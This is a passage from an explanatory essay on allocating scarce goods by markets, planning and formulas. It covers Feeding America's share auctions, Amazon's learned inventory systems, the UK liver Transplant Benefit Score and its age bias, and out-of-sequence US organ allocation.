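Now suppose each of them has 100 tokens, and certain delivery costs 200 tokens for the cereal, 100 for the pasta and nothing for the potatoes. C buys the pasta outright. D and E each buy a 50% chance of the cereal and take the potatoes if they lose. All three do better than they would by drawing lots, and none prefers another's purchase to its own.

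The weakness is that C can gain by lying. If it claims pasta is worth only 4 to it, the planner calculates that C would rather have a 50% chance of cereal, worth 5. Nobody would buy the pasta at 100, so its price has to fall. With these reports, the market balances only at 250 for cereal and 50 for pasta. C's tokens now buy a 75% chance of pasta and a 25% chance of cereal, and D and E share the rest.

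| Method | Worth to C | Worth to D | Worth to E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing lots | 6 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| Token market, honest reports | 8 | 5 | 5 | 18 |
| Token market, C understates pasta | 8.5 | 4 | 4 | 16.5 |

With honest reports, prices of 250 and 50 would also balance the market, but a planner who wanted the higher total would choose 200 and 100, which C's lie rules out.

The mathematician David Gale suspected that no cleverer design could avoid this kind of trade-off, and Zhou (1990), in *On a conjecture by gale about one-sided matching problems*, proved it. Take any method that assigns one item each to three or more people without real money. It cannot satisfy all three of these conditions:

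- It is efficient, so no other set of chances would make someone better off and nobody worse off.
- It is fair in the limited sense that people with the same preferences do equally well.
- Nobody can ever gain by misreporting.

Drawing lots can be inefficient, while people can gain by lying in the token market. A planner could also let C choose first every time, then D, then E. This is efficient and gives nobody a reason to lie, but it is plainly unfair.

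More computing power does not change this result, because the theorem already assumes that the planner can calculate without limit. The planner can learn how strong C's preferences are only from C. Token markets also have a separate, computational difficulty. *Computational Hardness of the Hylland-Zeckhauser Scheme* (2021) proves that finding even approximate prices is PPAD-complete. Problems in this class always have a solution, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Faster machines and better algorithms can reduce this difficulty for markets of practical size.

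Lying is less profitable when there are many participants. If C were one of a thousand food banks, its report would hardly change the price of pasta. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) credits Azevedo and Budish with making this precise in 2019. Budish had also designed a market for bundles of items, such as a student's courses, that comes close to meeting all three conditions. According to *How to Use Prices for Efficient Online Matching* (2026), this market is approximately efficient, limits envy to a single item, and leaves little to gain from lying when there are many participants.

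Zhou's theorem does not apply directly to Feeding America, which repeatedly allocates many loads to the same food banks. Food banks can save shares to spend later, so shares work much like real money. Prendergast thinks the system depends on this, and on a flow of over a million pounds of food a day that makes waiting bearable. People who need a school place or a hospital bed can't wait for a later allocation in the same way.

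Even so, food banks bid less than they think a load is worth. A food bank that values a load at 5,000 shares and expects its closest rival to bid 3,000 will offer a little more than 3,000. If the rival bids 3,500 instead, the rival wins the load despite valuing it at only 4,000. These guesses matter because each load attracts only 2.8 bidders on average. Prendergast argued for charging the winner the second-highest bid, which removes most of the reason to bid low, but the group preferred a rule that everyone could understand immediately.

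### Baby formula and AI matching

During the government shutdown of autumn 2025, families lost access to some programs that normally supply baby formula. Daryle Bascom, who runs operations at a food bank in Columbia, Missouri, tried to win a truckload of formula in the auction. Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* reports that he won a load of snacks for 3,000 shares, but a New York food bank won the formula with a bid of 40,000, more than Bascom had in his account. The average winning bid in Altmann's data from 2014 to 2017 was about 2,100 shares.

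The auction works worst in a shortage like this one, because it helps most when food banks want different things and here almost all of them wanted the same thing. The winner therefore depended partly on who had saved the most shares. New York had a larger budget because it has many poor families, but a planner trying to prevent the worst shortages might have split the truck among several cities. Food banks can split a truck themselves by bidding jointly, if they find partners before noon.

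Feeding America already uses AI outside its auctions. Shops and farmers can now offer surplus food by text message or email, and an AI-driven service finds a nearby food bank that will take it, according to Feeding America's *MealConnect FY25 Impact Report*. The auctions handle roughly 300 million pounds of food, a small part of the 4.1 billion pounds that Feeding America reports its network rescued in the 2024 fiscal year. Much of the rest comes from local stores, and *Making Retail Rescue Stronger than Before* (Costanzo, 2026) describes food banks' efforts to collect more of it.

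This resembles the old queue, with distance in place of the need score. Altmann simulated a similar rule for truckloads, offering each one to the nearest food bank, then the next nearest, until one accepted. It achieved 240 tons of benefit a day, compared with 320 for the Choice System, but cut transport by nearly half. The nearest willing taker is probably the right choice for a few crates of yogurt about to spoil. For a truckload of cereal, the service would also need to know how much each food bank wanted it.

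## Amazon and Walmart: central planning inside a firm

Feeding America gave up assigning food centrally, but large retailers assign goods that way every day. Managers at Walmart's head office in Bentonville, Arkansas, decide which items each shop stocks, and the shops do not bid against one another for them. The British economist Ronald Coase asked in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) why firms plan this way inside a market economy. He answered that finding suppliers and negotiating contracts costs money, so giving an employee an order is often cheaper than making a deal. A firm grows until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market.

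Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski built a case for socialism on this idea in *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019). Walmart's yearly sales exceed the output of most countries, and it coordinates its shops and warehouses by planning, so they argue that large-scale planning plainly works. They contrast Walmart with Sears, a department store chain whose chairman, Eddie Lampert, split the company into dozens of competing units. Sears went bankrupt in 2018, but it had been losing customers for years, so its collapse is weak evidence against internal markets. Walmart's success is better evidence, at least against the idea that planning must break down once an organization reaches a certain size.

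### How much to buy

Amazon plans for far more goods than Gosplan did. Amazon's job advertisement for a *Sr. Applied Scientist, Inbound Placement Algorithms* describes systems that place hundreds of millions of units a week. Amazon also has a forecasting model that covers hundreds of millions of products a day and uses weather and holidays as well as past sales. Amazon says the model contributed to a 20% improvement in regional forecasts.

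A forecast still has to become an order. If Amazon orders too little it loses sales, and if it orders too much it ties up money and space. Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, trained a neural network to choose the size of each order directly. Its score is the cash a product brings in:

reward = price × units sold − unit cost × units ordered

The network learned by replaying two years of history with different orders. This works if Amazon's orders do not affect demand, prices or delivery times, so that only the stock level changes in the replay.

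Past sales understate demand when a product runs out, but an online shop can use page views to estimate the missing sales. Suppose a product's page gets 1,000 views in a week, and the 600 views while it is in stock lead to 30 orders. At the same rate, the other 400 views would have led to 20 more, so the corrected demand is 50. This estimate still leaves out the needs of people who can't afford the product.

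In a test on 19 later weeks of data, the best learned system scored 79 on a scale where a hypothetical buyer who knew the future scored 100. A standard formula scored 65, and an adjusted version of it scored 74. Amazon then ran a randomized trial on 10,000 products for 26 weeks. The learned system held about 12% less stock than the existing one, with no measurable change in revenue.

*Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023) reports three more live trials, each covering thousands of products for several months. The table shows the change compared with the existing system.

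| Trial | Stock held | Units ordered | Sales | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −15.2% | +31.1% | no clear change | no clear change |
| 2 | +11.1% | −7.2% | +3.4% | +3.5% |
| 3 | +3.3% | no clear change | +1.8% | +2.7% |

The system in the first trial was trained in a simulator that modeled how long deliveries take. The simulator for the other two trials also modeled how much of an order arrives and when, and it predicted real stock levels better. The first system probably showed no gain because its simulator modeled suppliers inaccurately, even though its calculations were sound.

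Chinese retailers have since adopted similar methods. *DeepStock* (2026) describes a system at Alibaba that cut the time a unit sits in stock by one day for international products and two for domestic ones, without more frequent stockouts. Alibaba estimates that this reduces 5 billion yuan of stock by 350 million yuan, saving about 13 million yuan a year in the cost of capital. The paper compares the system with a simulated run of the old algorithm, which is weaker evidence than a randomized trial. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that standard learning methods were very sensitive to their settings. One method needed 32 attempts to beat a strong rival, but only 7 once the designers built in the classical rule of ordering up to a target level. According to *ORPR* (2025), JD.com began using a learned model in September 2025, and by October the model managed 331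 products.

These trials are good evidence that AI improves planning. However, the old system in each case also planned centrally, so the trials do not compare planning with a market.

### Where to put it

Deciding where to store goods is harder than deciding how many to buy. *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (Savorgnan, Ghai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ten units stored in New York and none in Los Angeles. When four customers in Los Angeles order, their units must cross the country. If each city had held five, the deliveries would have been local and cheaper. But if Amazon has always kept the stock in New York, its records contain only the expensive outcome, and a model trained on them may poorly predict the effects of a different placement.

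Amazon's real fulfillment software could work out what would happen if stock were placed differently, but it is too slow to run billions of times in training, so Savorgnan and colleagues trained a faster model to imitate it. They propose checking the imitation by replaying old page views through the real software with the stock in different places. Their early results show that the model is accurate for placements like those Amazon has already used, but not whether it is accurate in the harder case of unfamiliar placements.

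Amazon has also decentralized some decisions by splitting its American network into regions that each choose a warehouse for their own orders. *Improved Speed via Regional Fulfillment* (2026) argues that this can speed up delivery, even though a national system could copy any regional plan and would have other options as well. A customer's wait is the travel time plus the backlog at the warehouse. A system that picks the quickest warehouse for each order in turn can send an order to a distant warehouse and lengthen the wait for customers near that warehouse.

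### Prices that nobody pays

Thousands of products share each warehouse, so a good order for one can leave too little room for another. Eisenach, Ghai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management*, solve this with a second neural network that sets a price on storage space. The system that buys each product then subtracts the price of the space from its reward.

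Suppose a warehouse has 100 cubic feet free. A case of pillows takes up 3 cubic feet and earns $6, a case of batteries takes up 1 cubic foot and earns $4, and Amazon could sell 40 cases of each. At an internal price of $1 per cubic foot, Amazon would want all 80 cases, which need 160 cubic feet. At $3, storing a case of pillows costs $9, so Amazon would buy only the batteries and leave 60 cubic feet empty. At $2, pillows just break even, and 20 cases fill the space left by the batteries. The shadow price of space is $2 per cubic foot, because another cubic foot would hold a third of a case of pillows, which earns $2.

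The software that buys pillows needs this price but no information about batteries. Lange's planning board would have worked the same way, except that his factory managers might have ignored the rules, which the buying software can't do.

Orders take weeks to arrive, so the network also forecasts future prices. Eisenach and colleagues tested it in a simulation using a year of data for 250,000 products. Amazon has only one history of its own storage limits, so they invented 100 others, many of them tighter than the real ones. Without a storage price, the learned buying system overshot the limits by an average of 31%. With the new network, it overshot by 2.4% and earned slightly more than an older buying formula and pricing method, which overshot by 5.3%. Eisenach and colleagues call the older method's prices at a large online retailer "notoriously volatile," which matters because a buyer who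 orders at one price may receive the goods at another. *DRL Inventory Management with Supply and Capacity Risk Awareness* (2025) extends the idea to forecasting shadow prices for a network of warehouses.

Amazon also has separate systems for buying, placement, transport and warehouse capacity, which would be expensive to rebuild as one. *Consensus Planning with Primal, Dual, and Proximal Agents* (Maggiar, Dicker and Mahoney, 2024) describes how a coordinator can bring them to a joint plan. Suppose the next truckload is worth 100 to the buying system, minus 1 for each truckload already coming, and costs the capacity system 3 for each truckload already above 60. The buying system's plan alone would be 100 truckloads, and the capacity system's plan alone would be 60. The coordinator proposes a number and gives each system a price, each system returns its best plan or its costs, and the coordinator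 adjusts the number and prices until the plans match. The result is 70 truckloads, where one more is worth 30 to the buying system and costs the capacity system 30. The proof that this procedure converges assumes that costs change smoothly, so it does not cover choices such as whether to build a warehouse.

### Suppliers can refuse

Soviet managers earned bonuses by hiding capacity. Amazon's buying software doesn't earn bonuses, so it lacks that incentive, but Amazon's outside suppliers have their own interests. In *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design*, Bergemann, van Ryzin and Li (2026) point out that a firm can force its own departments to take part in a joint plan, whereas a supplier must choose to join and may lie about its costs.

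One proposal is a payment that makes honesty the supplier's best policy. Suppose the usual arrangement is worth 100 to the retailer and 50 to the supplier, and the best joint plan is worth 90 and 80. The supplier pays the retailer the 10 that the retailer loses under the plan and keeps a gain of 20. If the supplier instead exaggerated to get a plan worth 85 to it that cost the retailer 40, it would have to pay the 40 and end up 5 worse off than under the usual arrangement. The supplier's gain equals the combined gain of both firms, so it does best when the retailer chooses the plan with the largest total.

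This leaves the retailer with nothing, so Bergemann and colleagues add a fee. With a fee of 5, the retailer would get 5 of the 20 gained and the supplier would get 15. A fee of 25 would drive the supplier away and lose the whole gain, and the retailer doesn't know in advance how much the supplier gains. The paper also considers letting the retailer, which is the planner here, collect more by overstating the value of its usual arrangement, though this can lead to a worse plan. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that a retailer may be less credible if it both runs the scheme and takes part in it.

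A theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite shows that no scheme can always combine the best joint plan with honest reports, voluntary participation and a balanced budget. A firm avoids this problem internally by making participation compulsory. A state could do the same with its whole economy, but then people who lose under the plan could not refuse it.

### When headquarters should own the shops

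*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) examines when central control is better and how AI changes the answer. Its model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a cafe in a chain. Each manager can put effort into things that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighborhood likes to eat. Afterward the three divide the earnings, and each one's share depends on what it could earn without the others. A manager who owns a cafe can threaten to run it alone and so get a larger share, which is a reason to make the effort.

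The division follows a standard rule called the Shapley value. Each of the three receives what they would add by joining the business, averaged over every order in which the three could join one at a time. A manager joins last in a third of the orders and completes the business. In a sixth of them, the manager joins second, after headquarters. In the remaining half, the manager joins before headquarters and has to work alone, since the model does not let the two managers cooperate without it.

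Let v be what a little more effort adds when a manager works with headquarters and one cafe. Headquarters can multiply this by λ if it directs both cafes together, while a manager working alone achieves only a fraction α of it. Let w be what the effort adds to the complete business. The manager's return on effort is then:

if headquarters owns both cafes: w/3 + λv/6

if each manager owns a cafe: w/3 + v/6 + αv/2

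The first is larger when λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has at least as much reason to work hard when it owns the cafes, so above this threshold everyone works harder and central ownership produces more.

If λ = 1.5, v = 60 and α = 0.1, the threshold is 1.3 and central ownership is better. Excluding w/3, which is the same in both cases, the manager's return is 15 under central ownership and 13 as an owner. If α = 0.4, the threshold rises to 2.2, and the manager's return is still 15 under central ownership but 22 as an owner. Central ownership can still be better in this second case, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. This can happen if headquarters' effort matters much more than the managers' effort, for instance because it builds a forecasting system for the whole chain.

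The result changes if a cafe is useless without knowledge that only its manager has. Even if headquarters owns both cafes, it can use only one when it works with only one manager. The gain λ therefore disappears from the manager's return, leaving w/3 + v/6. Local ownership adds αv/2, so it is better however large λ is, which formalizes Hayek's argument about local knowledge.

AI weakens it by making knowledge transferable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's examples include software that learns experts' habits from transcripts and eye-tracking, and Walmart's use of sales data to learn at its Bentonville headquarters what a shopkeeper once knew about local tastes. Once headquarters can copy the knowledge, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

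Headquarters also has to process what it learns. If there are N shops, all alike, and it can handle only K of them, the condition becomes:

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 shops, λ = 1.5 and α = 0.1, headquarters must be able to handle at least 74 of them. Size also lowers the λ that the center needs. At α = 0.4, the threshold falls from 2.2 with two cafes to 1.41 for a headquarters that can handle 100 shops, so a λ of 1.5 is enough. This depends on the strong assumption that λ is the same for any combination of shops. The paper does not estimate λ or α for a real chain.

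### Early evidence and Goldfarb's reply

The examples of centralization in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's paper mostly predate modern AI. In the 1980s, the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a system that told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and by 1991 its software generated each shop's replenishment orders. The four largest US retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Firms that invest heavily in information technology also tend to grow larger, mainly in sales rather than staff.

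In the Walmart and Mrs. Fields cases, decisions moved to the center, but the market shares are harder to interpret. A chain can gain sales by getting lower prices from suppliers, whether or not its managers have any discretion. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also worry that concentrated economic power brings political power.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to the paper, Goldfarb argues that knowledge can also flow from headquarters to local owners. In a franchise, headquarters holds much of the tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains, while the local routines are already in a manual. AI could give a restaurant owner the demand forecasts and stock planning that only a large company could once afford. Platforms such as Shopify and Amazon's own marketplace already coordinate many small sellers who make their own decisions. Goldfarb also expects AI to spread quickly,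 and notes that 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by late 2024.

In the model, this amounts to AI raising α. With two cafes and λ = 1.5, raising α from 0.1 to 0.4 removes the guarantee that central ownership is better. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that the logic can reverse if headquarters' knowledge becomes transferable, but they expect coordination to keep favoring central control where decisions depend heavily on one another. In their workshop slides, they add that single AI agents have been beating teams of agents. This is weak evidence about shops because it concerns software working on one task, not owners with different customers.

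Goldfarb's point is strongest where shops have little effect on each other, as with a restaurant in Ohio and one in Texas, which would gain little from coordinating their menus. It is weaker for two warehouses that serve the same city, because they gain a lot from coordinating their stock.

### From a firm to a whole economy

Amazon's internal prices start from market prices. In the pillow example, the storage price of 2 depends on the margins of 6 and 4, which are what customers pay minus what suppliers charge. Madeka and colleagues treat Amazon's selling prices as outside its control because Amazon matches competitors' prices. Without those markets, a planner would need another way to get these numbers.

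A state could get much of the information that Amazon gets from markets. It could sell consumer goods in shops and watch what people buy, as Lange proposed, or give people budgets to spend, like the shares Feeding America gives food banks to bid for food. Planners could then use Kantorovich's method to value machines if they knew how each good is made, which Amazon learns partly from suppliers who compete for its business. A state could ask several of its own factories to bid, though they would need something to gain by bidding low.

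A national planner would find it harder to imitate the practice of replaying past data, which works because one retailer's order for pillows barely affects the price of cotton. If a single planner ordered every pillow in the country, its orders would change cotton prices and delivery times in ways that past data would not show. The planner could test different plans in randomly chosen towns, much as Amazon randomizes products, but such trials would suit decisions about stocking shop shelves better than a decision about the country's only steel mill.

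Amazon's customers can also shop elsewhere. Surveys that Madeka and colleagues cite found that only 15% to 23% of shoppers are willing to delay a purchase when an item is out of stock. Most of the rest buy something else or go to a competitor, so an empty shelf costs Amazon money at once. Soviet shops sold their stock even when shoppers had to queue. A public planner could measure queues and failed searches, or let several public suppliers compete for the same customers. Competition would work better, because officials can ignore a measurement more easily than a loss of income.

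Of these differences, bankruptcy poses the biggest problem for Phillips and Rozworski's argument. Walmart and Amazon survived in markets where most firms that planned badly went out of business. A centrally planned economy has only one national planner, so no rival can replace it when it fails. The state could still close its worst factories and shops, but only if it avoided the soft budgets of Soviet enterprises, whose losses the state covered.

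Amazon has a single measurable objective, which the job advertisement describes as maximizing "long term free cash flow," roughly the money left after costs and investment. A trial can therefore show which of two buying systems works better. A public planner could also choose one number, such as the number of people with enough to eat, and run the same kind of trial. The software would work equally well, but people would disagree about which number to choose. A shareholder who dislikes Amazon's objective can sell the stock and a customer can shop elsewhere, but a person who depends on a national planner for food can do neither.

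## Organ transplants: ranking patients by formula

A patient who needs a new liver can't go elsewhere either. Nearly every country bans the sale of organs, so a central registry usually ranks the people who are waiting and offers each organ to the person at the top. This is as close as any working system comes to a computer assigning a scarce good to named people. The calculation is easy, since only about 1,200 people a year join the UK's liver list. The hard parts are deciding what the formula should count and getting the people who handle the organs to follow it.

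### How the UK ranks liver patients

Until 2018 the UK offered most livers to the transplant center in the donor's zone, where doctors chose a patient by need. In 2013 a working group for NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, began looking for a system to minimize deaths on the waiting list and maximize patients' survival from the day they joined it. The group chose to rank patients by how much a given liver would help them. The National Liver Offering Scheme began in March 2018. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, believe it was the first scheme anywhere to offer organs by predicted benefit.

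The current rules are in NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). Super-urgent patients and a few other groups come first. If none of them can use a liver, software calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for most of the other patients who have a compatible blood group and weigh within 20 kg of the donor:

score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant

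The two predictions use 16 facts about the patient, such as age, blood tests and tumor size, and 6 about the donor. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer, and the hospital has 45 minutes to answer.

### Two patients and one liver

Suppose Ruth is 62 and Daniel is 30, and one donated liver would suit either of them. On average, Ruth would live another 0.8 years without it and 15 years with it, while Daniel would live another 3 years without it and 40 years with it. If a person's risk of death stays constant and their average remaining life is m years, they can expect to be alive for m × (1 − e^(−T/m)) of the next T years.

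Over five years, Ruth can expect to live 4.25 years with the liver and 0.80 without it, a gain of 3.45 years or about 1,260 days. Daniel can expect 4.70 years with it and 2.43 without it, a gain of 2.27 years or about 830 days. Ruth gets the offer because her gain is larger. The next table shows what happens when the planner counts more than five years.

| Years counted | Ruth's gain (years) | Daniel's gain (years) | First offer |
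|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 2.3 | Ruth |
| 10 | 6.5 | 6.0 | Ruth |
| 15 | 8.7 | 9.5 | Daniel |
| Whole lifetime | 14.2 | 37.0 | Daniel |

With a five-year horizon, the formula ignores the decades Daniel would live afterward. He and Ruth would both probably survive most of the five years with a new liver, so their ranking depends almost entirely on how soon each would die without one. Daniel would rank above Ruth only with a horizon of about 12 years or more, so even doubling it to ten would not change the decision.

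Narayanan, Wang and colleagues make the same point about the real scheme in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so predicted survival with a transplant is roughly 4.5 years for most groups and hardly affects the ranking. Among 1,808 eligible patients in data from Edinburgh's transplant unit, the median score was 1,317 days for people aged 60 or over and 706 for people aged 25 to 49, although their liver disease was equally severe. Predicted survival with a transplant was similar, at 1,599 days for the older group and 1,573 for the younger, but without one it was 263 and 861 days.

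Ruth's priority is easier to defend if another liver will arrive in a year. She has a 71% chance of dying before then, and Daniel has a 28% chance. Treating Ruth now and Daniel next year gives the two of them an expected 44.5 years of life in total, while the reverse order gives 44.9. The totals are almost equal, but the first order is much less likely to end in a death on the waiting list. The argument fails if another patient like Ruth joins the list before the second liver arrives, because that patient would rank above Daniel, whose score does not rise just because he has been waiting.

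### Cancer and the missing data

The prediction of survival without a transplant also had a fault. The scheme used separate statistical models for patients with and without liver cancer, and together they implied that a patient would live longer on the waiting list with cancer than without it. Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) pointed this out in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a letter to *The Lancet*.

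NHS Blood and Transplant already knew that cancer patients were at a disadvantage. In *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), its statisticians replayed a year of the scheme with 559 donors and 1,194 patients. Cancer patients made up 21% of the list but ranked first for only 5% of the livers. One cause was that the records contained few deaths from which to predict five-year survival, because most patients had received a transplant, died or left the list within two years of joining it.

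The statisticians tried 14 versions of the formula. They ruled out those that put cancer patients first for less than 10% of livers or more than 21%, the patients' share of the list. The version their working group recommended used survival estimates from published research instead of the sparse waiting-list records. It put cancer patients first for 15% of livers and resulted in 48 deaths or removals from the list because of worsening illness, compared with 49 under the original formula. It also yielded about 200 fewer patient-years of life, a loss of 5%. The group accepted this loss to give cancer patients a share it had decided was reasonable.

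Cancer patients tend to be older, so the correction reduced younger patients' share of transplants. People under 50 were 33% of the list, and their share of transplants fell from 29% to 24% in the recommended version. The statisticians reported this shift and still recommended the change, and the scheme adopted updated estimates in October 2022.

### How the age problem became public

A patient group warned about the five-year limit in 2015, three years before the scheme began. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the group told officials that the limit would understate the benefit to younger patients, and that a long wait would do more damage to their careers and families. The designers kept the limit because they had only five years of follow-up data readily available.

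By August 2023, younger patients were waiting an average of 156 days longer for a liver than people over 60, according to agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times*. That November, the *Financial Times* reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who had learned by accident that a score would decide whether she got a liver. Her doctors knew little about the score and could not override it, and she had nowhere to appeal. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She eventually found an online calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison, one of the critics who wrote to *The Lancet*, and saw how the formula treated people her age.

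A liver specialist in Birmingham told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant's simulations suggest a smaller disadvantage. In the recommended version, patients aged 17 to 39 were 17% of the list and received 14% of the livers, while people aged 60 or over were 33% of the list and received 45%. These are simulated averages, and individual patients like Meredith may still have almost no chance because of their combination of conditions.

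Patients also objected that the score counts days alive but ignores quality of life. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organizations, a patient who spent more than three years on the list recalled, "I wasn't living; I was existing." The scheme makes a limited allowance for patients whose conditions, such as unbearable itching, ruin their lives without making death imminent. The software sends about one liver in ten, chosen at random, to a separate list of these patients, ranked by waiting time.

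A formal review followed. PSC Support, a charity for people with the liver disease primary sclerosing cholangitis, describes the review's draft recommendations in *NLOS*. They included a score based on need, with measures of quality of life, an end to using age as an unadjusted variable, and a calculator and right of appeal for patients. The charity also complained that the health service had left some agreed changes unimplemented for more than five years. The review committee had finished by December 2025, according to *Medical Director Bulletin* (Manas, 2025). Ian Rowe, another of the critics who wrote to *The Lancet*, is co-leading the implementation. The policy in force from October 2025 still listed age among the 16 patient characteristics.

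More computing power would not have prevented any of this, because the software already ranked patients correctly by the number it had to maximize. That number was a convenient substitute for what the designers wanted. Better data could extend the formula's time horizon, but people would still have to decide how to weigh Ruth's urgency against Daniel's extra decades.

### The case for the formula

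Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years, that patients lived longer after joining the list, and that survival after transplants did not decline. The conference abstract *National liver offering scheme at 5 years* reports lower death rates one, three and six months after registration than in the year before the scheme, except during the worst of the COVID-19 disruption.

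Results over longer periods are less impressive. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the annual figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. The scheme also replaced regional sharing with national sharing when it introduced the score. As Narayanan and colleagues point out, very ill patients in badly served regions might have gained from national sharing alone. The reform probably saved lives, but the before-and-after figures can't show how many of those the benefit score saved.

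The formula also makes favoritism harder. Doctors used to choose patients without much formal reasoning or accountability, but now every center works from the same ranking. Outsiders could find the age and cancer problems because a formula gives the same answer to anyone who enters the same facts. Meredith tested it with an online calculator, which would not have been possible with a surgeon's judgment.

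Mistakes in a central formula spread more widely, though. In September 2019, an untested change was accidentally made to the liver software during an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes. For eight days it altered how many patients appeared in the national ranking.

Doctors still have a large role. Livers from donors who died after their hearts stopped go to a transplant center, which picks the patient. These livers are about twice as likely to fail, and they account for about a quarter of liver transplants under the scheme. PSC Support calls the centers' discretion "a lifeline" for some patients whom the score disadvantages. Surgeons may also refuse any offer. Between 2018 and 2025, the national scheme offered 6,147 livers, and surgeons turned down 2,006 of them at every ranked stage. Recipients were then found for 777 of those through a fast-track procedure, which lets hospitals depart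 from the ranking to save an organ but may start only when the rules allow.

### Leaving the list in the United States

In the United States, regional agencies called organ procurement organizations collect organs from donors and offer them to hospitals. For each organ, a computer produces a "match run," a list of eligible patients ranked by medical urgency, distance and other factors. Since about 2020, the agencies have increasingly skipped people on that list. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules, calls this allocation out of sequence. The Alliance's *Staying Compliant with OPTN Allocation Policy* (2025) reprints the OPTN's definition, which covers any offer or transplant that departs from the match run and breaks OPTN policy.

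Wilkerson (2025), who chairs the OPTN's working group on the problem, puts the out-of-sequence share for all organs at about 1% in 2019 and 18% in 2024 in *AOOS Workgroup Update*. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* puts the 2024 share at 19%. The kidney figures for 2020 and 2023 come from research in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, which the law firm Hooper Lundy summarizes in *New Study Finds Disparities in Out-of-sequence Distribution of Donated Kidneys* (2025). The 2024 kidney count comes from Yu (2026), *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*, an interview about a later study.

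| Period | Out of sequence, all organs | Out of sequence, kidneys |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 1% | |
| 2020 | | 342 (2%) |
| 2023 | | 2,927 (16%) |
| 2024 | 18% to 19% | 4,595 |
| June 2025 | 15.2% | |

Agencies defend skipping patients on the list as a way to avoid wasting kidneys. A kidney deteriorates in cold storage, and hospitals often refuse older or damaged ones. An agency can save hours by calling a hospital that usually says yes, even if that hospital's patient is far down the list. In OPTN's *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2025), the committee's chair noted that agencies often send out a hundred or more offers at a time, and that most offers arrive when the kidney has been cold for several hours longer than the official data show.

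Whether bypassing the ranked list saves kidneys depends on which ones the agencies divert. Suppose an agency has 100 kidneys that few hospitals want and 100 that many would accept. Following the list places 60 of the first group, and calling a willing hospital directly places 75, so bypassing the list saves 15 kidneys. Bypassing it for the second group saves none, because the list would have placed them all, and up to 100 patients lose their turn.

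The record since 2020 looks more like the second case than the agencies' defense implies. The share of kidneys that went to waste rose by 6.8% between 2020 and 2023, while out-of-sequence transplants grew almost ninefold. Yu's figures show that the median position at which agencies left the list fell from 393 to 28. These figures are not conclusive, since agencies may have been recovering more poor-quality kidneys, and an experienced coordinator may know after 28 refusals that a kidney is likely to go to waste. DPC (2025), an organization led by dialysis and kidney patients, asked the government to investigate whether out-of-sequence allocation reduced waste.

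The formula was designed to limit doctors' discretion, but the agencies could still skip patients, who usually had no way of knowing it. The *JAMA Internal Medicine* research found significant socioeconomic disparities in who received the diverted kidneys. *The New York Times*, which brought the practice to public attention, attributed part of the increase to favoritism and convenience.

### The federal response

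On February 21, 2025, the US health secretary ordered the OPTN to fix the problem of out-of-sequence allocation. OPTN (2025) submitted a plan on March 31 in response to demands for clearer definitions and for a way to make its members comply with the rules, including a federal provision on avoiding organ waste. Organ procurement agencies had treated that provision as permission to depart from the list's order. HRSA (2025), the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, said in a letter on May 30 that it considered out-of-sequence allocation a breach of the rules.

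In August the government launched a public dashboard that tracks out-of-sequence allocation for six types of organ. The June figure of 15.2% was below the 2024 level, which may reflect the pressure on agencies, though it covers only one month. Liyanage, Akizhanov and colleagues (2025) report in *Contemporary prevalence and practice patterns of out-of-sequence kidney allocation* that concern about the practice also halted work on continuous distribution, a new kidney policy that would combine the ranking factors into a single score.

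The OPTN's kidney committee also considered an official fast track, which would let agencies speed up offers for kidneys at risk of going to waste. The network's data advisers objected that nobody could audit it. Under the current system, inspectors cannot establish how long a kidney had been cold when an agency first offered it out of sequence, so they could not tell whether the agency faced a real emergency or acted for convenience. Automatic time stamps and temperature sensors could provide much of that evidence, and a faster system of offers would reduce the number of emergencies.

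Hospitals would still have reasons to refuse kidneys. In March 2026, the American Society of Nephrology commented on a proposed federal rule for organ procurement and blamed unused kidneys partly on misaligned incentives. Regulators judge transplant programs by the share of patients and transplanted kidneys that survive the first year, which exceeds 90% at most programs. A surgeon who accepts a doubtful kidney risks lowering the program's survival rate, even if the patient would live longer with it than on dialysis.

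## Rations in India and cash aid in Togo: automated decisions on who qualifies

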